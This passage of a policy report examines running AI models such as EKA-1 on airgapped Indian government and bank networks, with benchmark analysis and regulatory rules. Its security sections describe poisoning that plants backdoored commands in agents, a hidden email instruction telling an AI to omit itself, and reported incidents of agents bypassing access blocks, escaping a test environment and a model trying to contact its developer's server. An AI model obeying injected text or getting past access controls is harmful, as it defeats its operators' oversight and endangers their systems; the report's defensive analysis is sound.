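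| Model size | Prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The two results probably differ because the poison taught different things. Later training covers so many ordinary topics that it can easily remove a mild preference for Boeing, but it never includes the odd file path, so it doesn't correct a rule about it. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than poison that imitated conversations, which reached only 3.2 per cent.

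Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 for a clean model, and almost never issued the command when a prompt lacked the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would find the backdoor only by chance.

However, the 92.7 per cent figure took 0.1 per cent of the text, which was about half a million documents by the paper's numbers. A single training run used 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. In that run, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a reliable backdoor of this more dangerous kind.

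An air gap would have defeated the attack as tested, because the agent couldn't have downloaded anything. The failed attempt would also have left a suspicious command in the log. But Hu and colleagues think their method could plant any fixed command, and a command to delete a folder would not need a network connection.

### What poisoning means for Indian models

This risk applies to any model trained on web text, wherever its developer is based. AIKosh's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025) describes a collection of Indian-language text that Soket AI assembled with the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar from sources including news sites and the open web. They made it for a planned 120-billion-parameter model, but the page links it to EKA-1, so Soket probably used at least some of it to train EKA-1.

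It's hard to say how well the experiments apply to EKA-1. 250 documents of the size that Souly and colleagues used would make up about one in 15 million of its 6.5 trillion training tokens, a share 25 times smaller than the smallest that worked in their tests. Soket also trained EKA-1 on around 250 tokens per parameter, while the experiments used 20. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, so it could be higher or lower at 250 tokens per parameter than at 20.

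A ministry that runs a foreign model has to trust that the developer, or the developer's government, didn't deliberately plant a backdoor. Building the model in India removes the need to trust a foreign developer. The ministry has more influence over an Indian company and can ask to inspect its records. But an Indian model is still exposed to poisoned text that strangers post on the web.

Indian languages may also be easier targets. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill a larger share of the web in a language with little text online. If the number of planted documents matters more than their share, this alone wouldn't strengthen the attack. But a developer short of Odia or Assamese text may have to accept pages that an English filter would reject, which would let more planted pages through.

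Soket's collection lists a web address with each text, so an outside researcher can see where a passage came from and look for suspicious sites. Publishing the data also helps attackers, who can study which sources a developer uses, but a buyer can't check the origin of data it has never seen.

Some Indian models are built on foreign weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on Gnani AI's 30-billion-parameter model, states that the company started from a finished checkpoint of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Gnani then changed the model's vocabulary and trained it further on English and Indian-language text. If Nvidia's weights had a backdoor, this additional training might weaken it, as in the English-to-German experiment, or leave it intact, as in the experiments with agents. There's no evidence that Nvidia's weights, or those of any Indian model, contain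 a backdoor. But an agency that wants to trace all of the model's training data would find only the later part in Gnani's records.

A defender who can't find a backdoor can still limit what it does. Important answers should come with the source passage, so that a reader can notice when the model has changed a figure. For a major decision, an agency could put the same question to a model from another developer. This helps less if both developers trained on the same web text, because both models may have learned from the same poisoned data.

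### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one long string of tokens. Developers train it to follow the user's instructions and treat the passages as reference material, but nothing in the design enforces this. If a passage contains an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Unlike a backdoor, it requires no access to the training data.

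Suppose an intelligence office imports thousands of captured emails and asks its airgapped model which of them mention a certain port. The sender of one email expected this and added a line telling any AI model to leave the message out. The malware scan at the gap finds nothing, because the line is plain text. A signature on the package doesn't help either, since the email is genuine. If the model follows the instruction, it leaves the email off its list, and the office may never find out.

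On a connected system, the greater danger is that an injected instruction makes the model send secrets to the attacker, for example by opening a web address that contains them. An air gap blocks this. Secrets can still leak more slowly if the model copies a line from a secret file into a report that someone later approves for release. Staff should therefore check the text of anything the model has written before it leaves the network, rather than rely on its title or stated classification.

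Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents reduces the problem without solving it. It's safer to design the system so that obeying such an instruction achieves little. The office could keep documents from hostile or unknown sources in a separate index and have the model read them without access to the office's secret files. A keyword search for the port's name would also find the email that the model left out.

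Prompt injection can also set off a trained backdoor. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the trigger was a rare character string in supporting text, such as a log extract. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on 10.5 per cent of those prompts. On an airgapped network, someone would have to bring that string in through an imported file, so removing unusual characters at the gap would be a simple precaution. This wouldn't stop the file-path trigger, which looks like any other path and can appear on the victim's machine without the attacker's help.

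### Agents that run commands

A model that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an agent can also change files, run programs and log in to other systems. It can do damage even without an attacker. Soket built EKA-1 partly for agentic work and has published no safety results for it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server (AI Incident Database, *Services Australia*). It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

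An agent on an airgapped network couldn't have reached the Medicare portal, so isolation fully protects outsiders from this kind of accident, but it doesn't protect the agency's other computers. An agent asked to compile a report on spare parts might be denied access to a database, look for another way in, and find a password in an old script. The database would be an obstacle to finishing its task, as the Medicare portal was.

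This may even happen more easily inside an airgapped network, because security patches arrive late and staff who believe that nobody can get in have less reason to lock internal systems. The agency also has to notice an agent's strange behaviour itself, whereas on the open internet an outside company might notice and complain.

The Medicare agent bypassed access blocks, so telling an agent what it may not do isn't enough. Hu and colleagues recommend controls on the agent's actions, which work whether the cause is a backdoor, an injected instruction or the agent's own persistence. In the spare-parts case, the agent would have its own account, which could only read two tables. It would run inside a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that staff can delete afterwards. A separate program would compare each command with a list of permitted ones, and a person would have to approve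 any command that changes or deletes data.

These controls have to be separate from the agent, or it may find a way to change them. A virtual machine can have flaws too, and it isn't an air gap. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Backups that the agent can't reach are therefore worth having even if all the other controls seem to work.

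Someone who has to approve 200 harmless commands a day will soon stop reading them, and their approval then fails as a safeguard. The agency can avoid this by letting the agent read freely within its narrow permissions and requiring approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Isolation as one layer

An air gap delays security patches and didn't save Natanz, so one could conclude from these cases that it is an expensive source of false confidence. The usual reply is that nobody should rely on it alone. Lynn drew this lesson from 2008, when he said the Pentagon realised it "couldn't rely on passive defenses and firewalls and software patches", according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Cyberspace is the new domain of warfare*. The department kept its classified networks off the internet and added methods for finding intruders who were already inside.

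The reply is convincing as long as an agency also pays for the other layers of security. An air gap greatly reduces the number of people who can attack a system. The other controls still have to deal with the fewer, more capable attackers who remain, and with the organisation's own staff and software.

| Threat | What the air gap changes | What helps with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Leaves no outside traffic to tap | Internal encryption, shielded rooms |
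| Breach at an AI provider | Removes it, since the provider holds nothing | Protection for the agency's own logs and index |
| Remote intrusion | Blocks direct access | Internal passwords, patches and monitoring |
| Insider | Makes it harder to take data out | Permissions for each user, independent logs, two-person approval |
| Infected removable media | Nothing, and makes this a main way in | Controlled transfers, scanning, one-way links |
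| Tampered software | Cuts contact with the attacker | Trusted sources, tests outside the gap, fewer programs |
| Backdoor learned in training | Blocks only actions that need a connection | Traceable training data, visible sources, limits on actions |
| Prompt injection | Blocks direct leaks to the outside | Separate indexes, checks on exported text |
| Theft of the device | Nothing | Disk encryption, few stored documents, physical security |
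| Agent causing damage | Protects outside systems only | Narrow permissions, approval of risky commands, backups |

An agency doesn't need all of these controls on the first day. If it only wants answers from its manuals, it can keep the model from running commands, which removes the risk of a runaway agent and most of the harm a backdoor could do. It would still need the controls on documents, users and transfers, but most of them are ordinary security measures that a well-run classified network should already have.

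## How the Indian models compare with others an agency could run

An agency needs those controls whichever model it installs. The choice of model affects the quality of the answers, the cost of working in Indian languages and who can withhold the next version. On Soket's own tests, EKA-1 ranks first in one kind of coding exercise but trails the best foreign models of its size on Indian-language tasks.

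### Four ways to get a model

An agency can download an open-weight model and run it offline, whether the model is Indian, such as EKA-1 or one of Sarvam's, or foreign, such as Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8. It can also pay a foreign company to install a closed model, whose weights the developer doesn't publish, on the agency's own machines. If it uses a hosted frontier model, one of the most capable available, it gives up the air gap for that work.

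A closed model installed on site is the hardest of these options to assess from India. The Canadian company Cohere advertises private installations, "on-prem or isolated VPCs", in the menu above its post *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a walled-off part of a cloud company's data centre, so only the on-premises version could be airgapped. It isn't clear whether Cohere or any of its competitors would sell one to an Indian ministry, let alone to the armed forces. A buyer would have to ask each vendor about that, and about what happens to the model when the licence runs out.

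| Choice | Can it run airgapped? | Can the agency retrain it? | Who could withhold the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian open-weight model | Yes | Yes, under a licence such as Apache 2.0 | The Indian developer |
| Foreign open-weight model | Yes | Usually, depending on the licence | The foreign developer or its government |
| Foreign closed model on site | Only if the vendor agrees | Only as far as the contract allows | The vendor or its government |
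| Hosted frontier model | No | Only through the provider's own service | The provider or its government, which can also cut off the current version |

### EKA-1's scores

Soket AI published a comparison of EKA-1 with seven open-weight models of similar size. Sarvam-30B is the only other Indian model among them. All scores are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | EKA-1 | Place of 8 | Best other model |
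|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 80.5 | 5th | Qwen3.8-27B, 91.9 |
| MILU | The same, in Indian languages and on Indian subjects | 49.9 | 4th | Muse-Glimmer, 72.6 |
| XQuAD-IN | Find an answer in a passage in an Indian language | 86.0 | 4th | Muse-Glimmer, 90.2 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 82.7 | 6th | Muse-Glimmer, 88.3 |
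| IFEval | Obey precise instructions about form | 72.6 | 8th | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 94.5 |
| HumanEval | Complete a short Python function | 95.1 | 1st | GPT-OSS-20B, 90.9 |
| HumanEval+ | The same, with stricter checks | 89.6 | 1st | GPT-OSS-20B, 86.0 |
| MBPP | Write a short Python program from a description | 89.9 | 6th | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 95.5 |
| MBPP+ | The same, with stricter checks | 75.1 | 8th | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 82.8 |
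| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems | 92.0 | 7th | Muse-Glimmer, 95.1 |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 92.2 | 7th | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 98.2 |

No outside group appears to have tested EKA-1 yet, so these figures are the only ones a buyer has.

EKA-1's first place on HumanEval is less impressive than it looks. The test has 164 problems, and the percentages work out to 156 solved by EKA-1 and 149 by GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's small open-weight model. Gemma solved only 57 (34.8%), yet it has the best score on MBPP, which asks for very similar programs. GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model, shows the same odd pattern, with 41.5% on HumanEval and 88.9% on MBPP. A model that writes good short programs for one test can write them for the other, so the likeliest explanation is that the testing software failed to read some models' HumanEval answers, perhaps because they wrapped the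 code in an explanation. This also suggests that Soket ran at least some of its competitors' tests itself, since Google is unlikely to have published such a low score for Gemma.

MBPP is a more believable measure of EKA-1's coding ability, and EKA-1 ranks sixth on it. It ranks last on the stricter version of MBPP, but only by one problem out of 378. EKA-1 is probably about as good as the rest of the group at writing short Python functions.

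EKA-1's last place on IFEval matters more to an office, because a document assistant has to follow standing instructions such as "use only these passages" and "reply in Hindi". IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs or without commas. Soket used the strict version, in which a model fails a prompt if it breaks any of the instructions in it. EKA-1 failed on 27 per cent of prompts and Gemma on between 5 and 6 per cent.

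MILU is the test closest to Indian government work. Its questions come largely from Indian examinations, and its average usually covers ten Indian languages and English, as *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes. Each question has four options, so pure guessing scores 25. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

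EKA-1's score of 49.9 then corresponds to answering about 33 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing, and Muse-Glimmer's 72.6 to about 63 per cent. EKA-1 is effectively tied for fourth place, since the models ranked fourth to seventh are within 1.6 points of each other.

An average over eleven languages can also hide a weak one. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports averages with and without Odia because models scored lower in Odia for reasons its researchers couldn't explain. The researchers have also audited the benchmarks they use, and a revised version of MILU, MILU 1.5, exists, so the scores may change. MILU covers fewer than half of the 22 scheduled languages that officials say EKA-1 supports, so the score of 49.9 doesn't measure performance in Maithili or Santali, for example.

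### What further training may do to EKA-1

EKA-1 hadn't had reinforcement learning when Soket tested it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to each task, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Soket had only fine-tuned EKA-1 on examples of good answers, while most of the competing models had been through both stages. Soket attributes EKA-1's weaker results in mathematics and on IFEval to this difference, and plans to publish safety and agentic results once the reinforcement learning is finished.

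Soket is probably right that the extra stage will raise those scores, but Gnani AI's experience with its own 30-billion-parameter model suggests that it could also do harm. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that Gnani rewarded its model for correct mathematics, multiple-choice answers, well-formed data files and successful use of office software. The model's score on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0 to 85.8 per cent. But on a test of reading passages in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent.

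None of the rewards in reinforcement learning had depended on the language of the answer, and English answers happened to earn slightly more. The model could apparently still read the passages, but it would have answered a Tamil-speaking clerk in English nine times out of ten. Gnani also trained a separate, unreleased version with a reward for using the right language, among other changes. That version scored 60.0 on following instructions in Indian languages, compared with 33.1 for the released version and 40.5 for the model before reinforcement learning.

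Gnani found that 94 per cent of the improvement in the mathematics score came from the model more often putting its final answer in the box that the marking program looked for. Accuracy on boxed answers barely changed. Answer formatting probably distorted Gemma's HumanEval score too, which is a good reason for an agency to read a sample of the answers itself before relying on a score.

When Soket releases a new EKA-1, an agency should test it from scratch, both in the languages the agency uses and on long documents. Gnani's model has the same number of Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers as EKA-1, because both follow the layout of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Gnani started from Nvidia's weights, while Soket apparently built a similar structure and trained its own. Before its final training, Gnani's model scored 95.9 on finding exact details in texts of 8,000 tokens but only 37.3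 at 64,000. Later training raised its average across five lengths from 57.1 to 84.0. EKA-1 uses a different form of attention and may do better or worse.

Soket has yet to publish safety results for EKA-1 in Indian languages, and it should, as Gnani has for its own model. On a test of 5,965 examples in 12 Indian languages, Gnani's model gave an acceptable response 86.5 per cent of the time. It did worst on gender and caste discrimination, at 70.3 per cent, and political manipulation, at 72.5 per cent. A ministry drafting replies to the public would want those two figures for EKA-1 before almost any others. Soket's lack of agentic results is an equally serious gap, since it built EKA-1 partly for agentic work.

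### Sarvam's larger model, and Dhīr

EKA-1 is hard to compare with Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model because the two have few tests in common. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam publishes results for that model on IndiVibe, in which people choose the answer they prefer, but not on MILU. Sarvam publishes a MILU score for its 30-billion-parameter model, which a buyer could compare with the 48.3 for the same model in Soket's table to see how much the result depends on who runs the test.

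Outside researchers have tested Sarvam's models against foreign ones, with unfavourable results. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand what a speaker implies, in languages including Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma-4-31B chose the right interpretation 86 per cent of the time and Sarvam-105B 77 per cent. The gap was wider in translation, where Gemma scored 0.81 and Sarvam 0.66 on COMET, an automatic quality measure. Cohere's Command-A-111B scored 0.78 in translation but was slightly behind Sarvam at choosing interpretations. Gemma had no special training in Indian languages. Its weights take up about 62 GB at 16 bits and fit on one 80 GB card, whereas Sarvam's take up about 210 GB and need at least three.

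*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared the factual knowledge of Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam-30B in ten languages. Gemma scored higher in all of them, by 13.5 points in English and by 17.4 to 28.3 points in the Indian languages, with the largest gap in Hindi. Sarvam scored lowest in Tamil, at 33.2 per cent.

Two things may have widened those gaps. A smaller Gemma model marked the answers, and models may favour answers written in the style of their own family. Gemma 4 31B also uses all its weights for every token, while Sarvam-30B is a mixture of experts and does far less arithmetic. Neither seems big enough to explain a 28-point gap in Hindi.

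This evidence is hard to reconcile with the headline of Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages*, which said that models from Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket "outperform global rivals on Indic benchmarks". The claim dates from the AI summit in early 2026 and may have been true of the rivals and tests chosen then. But in Soket's own table, three foreign models score higher than both Indian ones on MILU.

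ZenteiQ has published too little about Dhīr to make such a comparison. Its full technical report had not been published when Makhana Mornings checked on 4 November, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since. Besides their weak factual recall, the models accept only text, so a scanned form must first go through separate text-recognition software, and any digit misread there carries through to the answer.

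ZenteiQ tested Dhīr's instruction-following only in English. A good score would be weak evidence that the model follows instructions well in Marathi, since reinforcement learning made Gnani's model better at following instructions in general but worse in Indian languages.

Chariot-1, the late November release, can't be placed at all yet, because IANS reported no benchmark scores for it.

### What Indian languages cost in tokens

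The usual argument for an Indian model is that foreign ones break Indian scripts into too many tokens. Researchers measure this as fertility, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. An airgapped agency pays no per-token fees, but higher fertility still slows responses, uses more memory and reduces the length of document that fits in one session.

*IndicDBBench* (2026) found that the same question took on average 6.0 times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, and 5.4 times as many in Tamil, across the tokenizers of several foreign models. Meta's Llama 3.3 needed 8.7 times as many for Telugu. At the average Telugu ratio, a 20-page file that takes 10,000 tokens in English would take 60,000, nearly as many as EKA-1 can handle in one session. Models also tended to lose more accuracy in the languages their tokenizers split into the most tokens, with a correlation of 0.59 across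 24 model-language pairs. Part of this is probably because the same languages are scarce in the training text.

EKA-1 avoids most of this overhead. Soket reports that Qwen3 needs about 3.2 times as many tokens as EKA-1 for the same text in the most widely spoken Indian languages.

A foreign tokenizer can also be efficient in Indian languages. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) ranks tokenizers by their average fertility (tokens per word) in Indian scripts on a standard set of sentences. Sarvam-30B's came first at 2.14, followed by the older Sarvam-1's at 2.30 and then a Google tokenizer, from the small Gemma-3-1B. Sarvam-M, an Indian model that uses a French company's tokenizer, needed 4.87 tokens per word, more than twice as many as Sarvam-30B. A tokenizer's efficiency in these languages depends on how many Indian-language entries the developer includes in its vocabulary, and Google included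 many.

A developer can also improve a foreign model's tokenizer for Indian languages. Gnani added 32,000 entries to Nvidia's tokenizer and set each new entry's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that spelled it. Average fertility, the number of tokens per word, fell 39 per cent across eight Indian languages, from 3.55 to 2.18.

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Indian-language text still took 1.84 times as many tokens in Latin letters as in its own script, and Tamil rose from 2.3 to 6.0 tokens a word. An agency whose staff type in Latin letters should count the tokens in their real messages before it compares models.

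### Does the model have to be Indian?

Going by published scores alone, an agency choosing a model for a sealed network today would probably pick a foreign one. Gemma 4 beats EKA-1 by about 20 points on MILU, fits on similar hardware and runs just as well without a network. The foreign models' lead may grow, because Nvidia has added a stage of Indian-language training to its latest open-weight model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes producing about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages for this stage, mostly by having Gemma translate English documents. By comparison, Soket trained EKA-1 on 6.5 trillion tokens across all languages.

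However, Odia training text translated from English covers subjects that English speakers write about, so it is unlikely to contain much on Odisha's land records. Indian developers who collect local text could build models that handle local subjects better, though EKA-1's MILU score suggests that Soket's collection hasn't yet given its model this advantage.

An agency can retrain any model that has published weights and a permissive licence, although the freedom to retrain is often given as a reason to buy Indian. Gnani, for example, started from Nvidia's base model and raised its MILU score from 40.6 to 53.2 with further training on English and Indian-language text. The stages that led to the released model took about 53,000 GPU-hours, not counting failed runs and experiments. That is a fifteenth of what Soket used for EKA-1's final run. The gains were largest where the original model was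 weakest. In a smaller trial, the Kannada score rose by 14.4 points while the Hindi score fell by 1.8. English performance also fell, by ten points on one difficult knowledge test.

Local skill is a better argument. In an early run, Gnani's engineers tried to train only the new vocabulary entries, but a side effect of the training method gradually changed the old ones too, by about 4 per cent. The model scored 34.0 on a common-sense test, not far above guessing, compared with 79.0 for Nvidia's original model. The engineers traced the fault and fixed it by restoring the old entries after every step. A country with people who can do this can keep adapting whatever model it has, even if foreign companies stop publishing weights. Much of that skill can come from working on foreign models, but planning a model's data and design from the beginning teaches things that adapting one doesn't. India's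 developers have had help even with that, as Nvidia gave Sarvam technical support while it trained its two large models, according to CIOL.

Knowing what a model was trained on is a weaker reason to choose an Indian one. Soket's published collection lets a buyer trace some text to its source, but Nvidia has also released a large part of the training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, the model Gnani started from.

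A model's country of origin can affect its behaviour, and the fullest evidence concerns Chinese models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

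Only the last of these results clearly concerns nationality. Resistance to hijacking depends on how much the developer trains a model for it, and Soket has published no comparable test, so an agency has no grounds to assume that EKA-1 would do better than DeepSeek. On an airgapped network, hijacking matters mainly for AI agents that can change internal files. Cleared staff also have little reason to trick a model into writing malware.

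The slant in the answers, by contrast, remains when the model is airgapped, because it is in the weights. It also varies by language. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. None of those is an Indian language, so a foreign ministry or an army intelligence office could ask a Chinese model about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, in Hindi, English and Assamese, and see whether the answers change. The problem hardly arises when summarising pension files. An Indian model could also be slanted, since its developer relies on the Indian government for money and computing.

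The American evaluation also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but American models are also foreign to India. Cohere's announcement in October 2026 that a Qwen model had tried to contact an Alibaba server during a test deserves similar caution. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Cohere saw this less than once in 100,000 calls. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt.

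A ministry buying a single system has fairly little reason to insist on an Indian model, unless its work touches on subjects where a foreign slant would do damage. India has a stronger reason to keep funding such models, because their main benefits are skilled people and a fallback if foreign weights are no longer available. The government can fund them directly without making every department use them. A department that must have an Indian model could also consider one built on foreign weights, like Gnani's, if the rules allow it.

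### How far behind the frontier

No one has run EKA-1 and the leading hosted models through the same hard tests. The tests in Soket's table are too easy to show how they compare, since several small models already score above 95 per cent in mathematics.

By a rough estimate based on GPT-OSS-20B, EKA-1 is about two years behind the frontier, perhaps more. EKA-1 beats GPT-OSS-20B on five of Soket's eleven tests and loses on six, so the two are about level. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B in August 2025 and described it as similar to o3-mini, a January 2025 model that wasn't OpenAI's strongest even then. Reinforcement learning should narrow EKA-1's gap with the frontier somewhat.

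Larger open-weight models are closer to the best American models than the Indian models are. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months, so other developers' tables may also understate how far behind their models are. The eight-month figure is an overall estimate, and the gap varies widely by task.

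| Task | GPT-5.5, hosted | DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Moving software to another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Fixing bugs in public software projects | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's combined scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

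The official's remark that some Indian models had reached "80 per cent" of the leading models' capacity means little without a named test, because the percentage can vary widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, reached 91 per cent of GPT-5.5's score on fixing bugs but 45 per cent on cybersecurity.

The gap matters most in cybersecurity, and it hadn't closed by the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, was still significantly below the most recent leading models. The gap also matters for agents that must complete long software tasks alone, and for analysis in which an early mistake ruins the conclusion.

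Distance from the frontier matters much less for most of the uses officials have proposed. Finding a torque figure in a manual, summarising a file, filling in a form or drafting a routine letter needs a model that reads the supplied text accurately and follows instructions. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* found Gemma 4 31B almost level with GPT-5.4 Mini, a small hosted model, even on factual questions without documents. EKA-1 scored 86.0 on reading passages in Indian languages, about four points below the best model in its group. Its score of 72.6 on following instructions is a bigger obstacle to this kind of office work than its distance from the frontier.

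## How a ministry or a bank would buy, test and run such a model

Civil offices will probably start with a model that answers staff questions from official documents, since a small model can do this. Few Indian rules require an air gap for such work, though the rules on secret files come close. The rules on banking and personal data mostly require an organisation to keep control of its data, which it can do with an ordinary on-premises server.

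A hypothetical pension department has 500 clerks who reply to pensioners in Hindi, Marathi and Tamil. They spend much of the day searching several thousand circulars for the right rule, and some circulars cancel earlier ones. The department wants a model that finds the rule and drafts the reply. A bank could use the same kind of system to help branch staff find rules in its lending circulars.

### Choosing the task and sorting the data

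In 2025, an expert committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking regulator, suggested how banks might rank AI uses by risk. Its report on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) classes summarising internal documents as low-risk, customer chatbots as medium-risk and credit decisions as high-risk (RBI, 2025). On that scale, the pension assistant is low-risk as long as a clerk reads every draft. If it sent replies itself, it would move up at least one class.

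The department then sorts its documents by sensitivity. The pension rules are public, internal circulars are meant for staff but are not secret, and pensioners' files contain addresses and bank account numbers. A sensible pilot would leave out the pensioners' files, because the clerks mainly need help with the rules.

The RBI wants banks to name the people responsible for this sorting. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) describes draft rules from July that aim to make banks more accountable for the quality and management of their data. A bank that has appointed a data owner for its loan files knows whom to ask before adding them to a search index.

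A department in the finance ministry faces an extra obstacle. On 29 January 2025 the ministry's Department of Expenditure told all the ministry's departments that AI tools and apps, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, "may be strictly avoided" on office devices, citing the confidentiality of government data (Rediff, 2025). *ChatGPT, DeepSeek banned as Finance Ministry tightens AI security policies* (People Matters, 2025) lists the Department of Financial Services among the recipients, but no other ministry.

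The reason for the note doesn't apply to a model on the department's own server, which sends no data out. But the wording covers AI tools on office computers in general, so it could cover a chat page that clerks open on them. A finance ministry department should get a written exception before spending any money.

### Which rules require an air gap

The strictest rules protect classified files. According to press reports at the time, government guidance sent to ministries in 2022 reserved secret and top secret material for closed networks with government-approved encryption. It allowed the lower grades, confidential and restricted, to travel over the internet with strong commercial encryption. A model that reads secret files would have to run inside a closed network, which can link offices in several cities and still be airgapped.

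The rules for personal data are looser. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations to protect the data with reasonable safeguards and lets them send it abroad, except to countries the government restricts. A pension department can process data to provide a state benefit without asking each pensioner for new consent. The Act also lets the central government exempt state bodies entirely on grounds such as national security and public order. The Act's implementing rules came out in November 2025 and most duties apply 18 months later, so on that timetable the department has until May 2027 to comply.

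Banks have had a stricter rule on payments since April 2018, when the RBI ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India. The RBI later explained that they may process a domestic payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within a day. Because Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days, the rule seems to bar banks from sending payment records to Claude Fable 5 on foreign servers, though it wouldn't stop them from using an American company's servers in Mumbai.

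FREE-AI, a committee report, deals with AI more directly. It recommends safeguards so that sensitive customer data "remains within secure environments under the control of the institution", especially when a bank uses an open-source or outside model. A bank's own connected server easily meets this advice, and a rented private cloud might, depending on who holds the keys and can read the data.

On 3 December the RBI issued the newest guidance, on how banks, other lenders and credit information companies should manage the risks of models, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). These firms remain responsible for what a model does even if they bought it, and should have it independently validated whatever assurances the seller gives. A board committee should approve any high-risk model. EconoTimes mentions no rule on where a model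 must run, and the RBI said further requirements for AI may follow.

| Rule or advice | Who has to follow it | What it asks for | Does it require an air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry note, 2025 | The ministry's own departments | No AI apps on office devices | No |
| Guidance on classified material, 2022 | All ministries | A closed network for secret and top secret files | In effect, yes |
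| Data protection Act, 2023 | Most holders of personal data | Reasonable safeguards | No |
| RBI payment-data rule, 2018 | Payment companies and banks | Storage only in India | No |
| FREE-AI report, 2025 | Advice to banks and other lenders | Sensitive data in places the institution controls | No, local control |
| RBI model guidance, December 2026 | Banks and other lenders | The institution's own checks, and human control | No |

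Two more sets of RBI rules affect where a bank runs a model. RBI's outsourcing directions for commercial banks (2025) have separate parts on cloud services and on outsourcing across borders, so a bank using a hosted model has to satisfy both if the servers are abroad. DSCI (2026), an industry body for data security, reported that the RBI merged its cybersecurity rules for commercial banks into one set on 31 July 2026, effective the same day. A bank that runs the model on its own premises avoids most of the outsourcing rules but still has to follow the cybersecurity rules.

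The pension department could host the model in its own server room or at the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which runs computing for the central government. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that the government has ordered an AI computer of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second, for NIC's Delhi data centre. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the machine has the computing power of roughly 1,100 H100s. A department that needs two cards could presumably share it cheaply. The department's data would stay in government hands, but it would depend on NIC's network.

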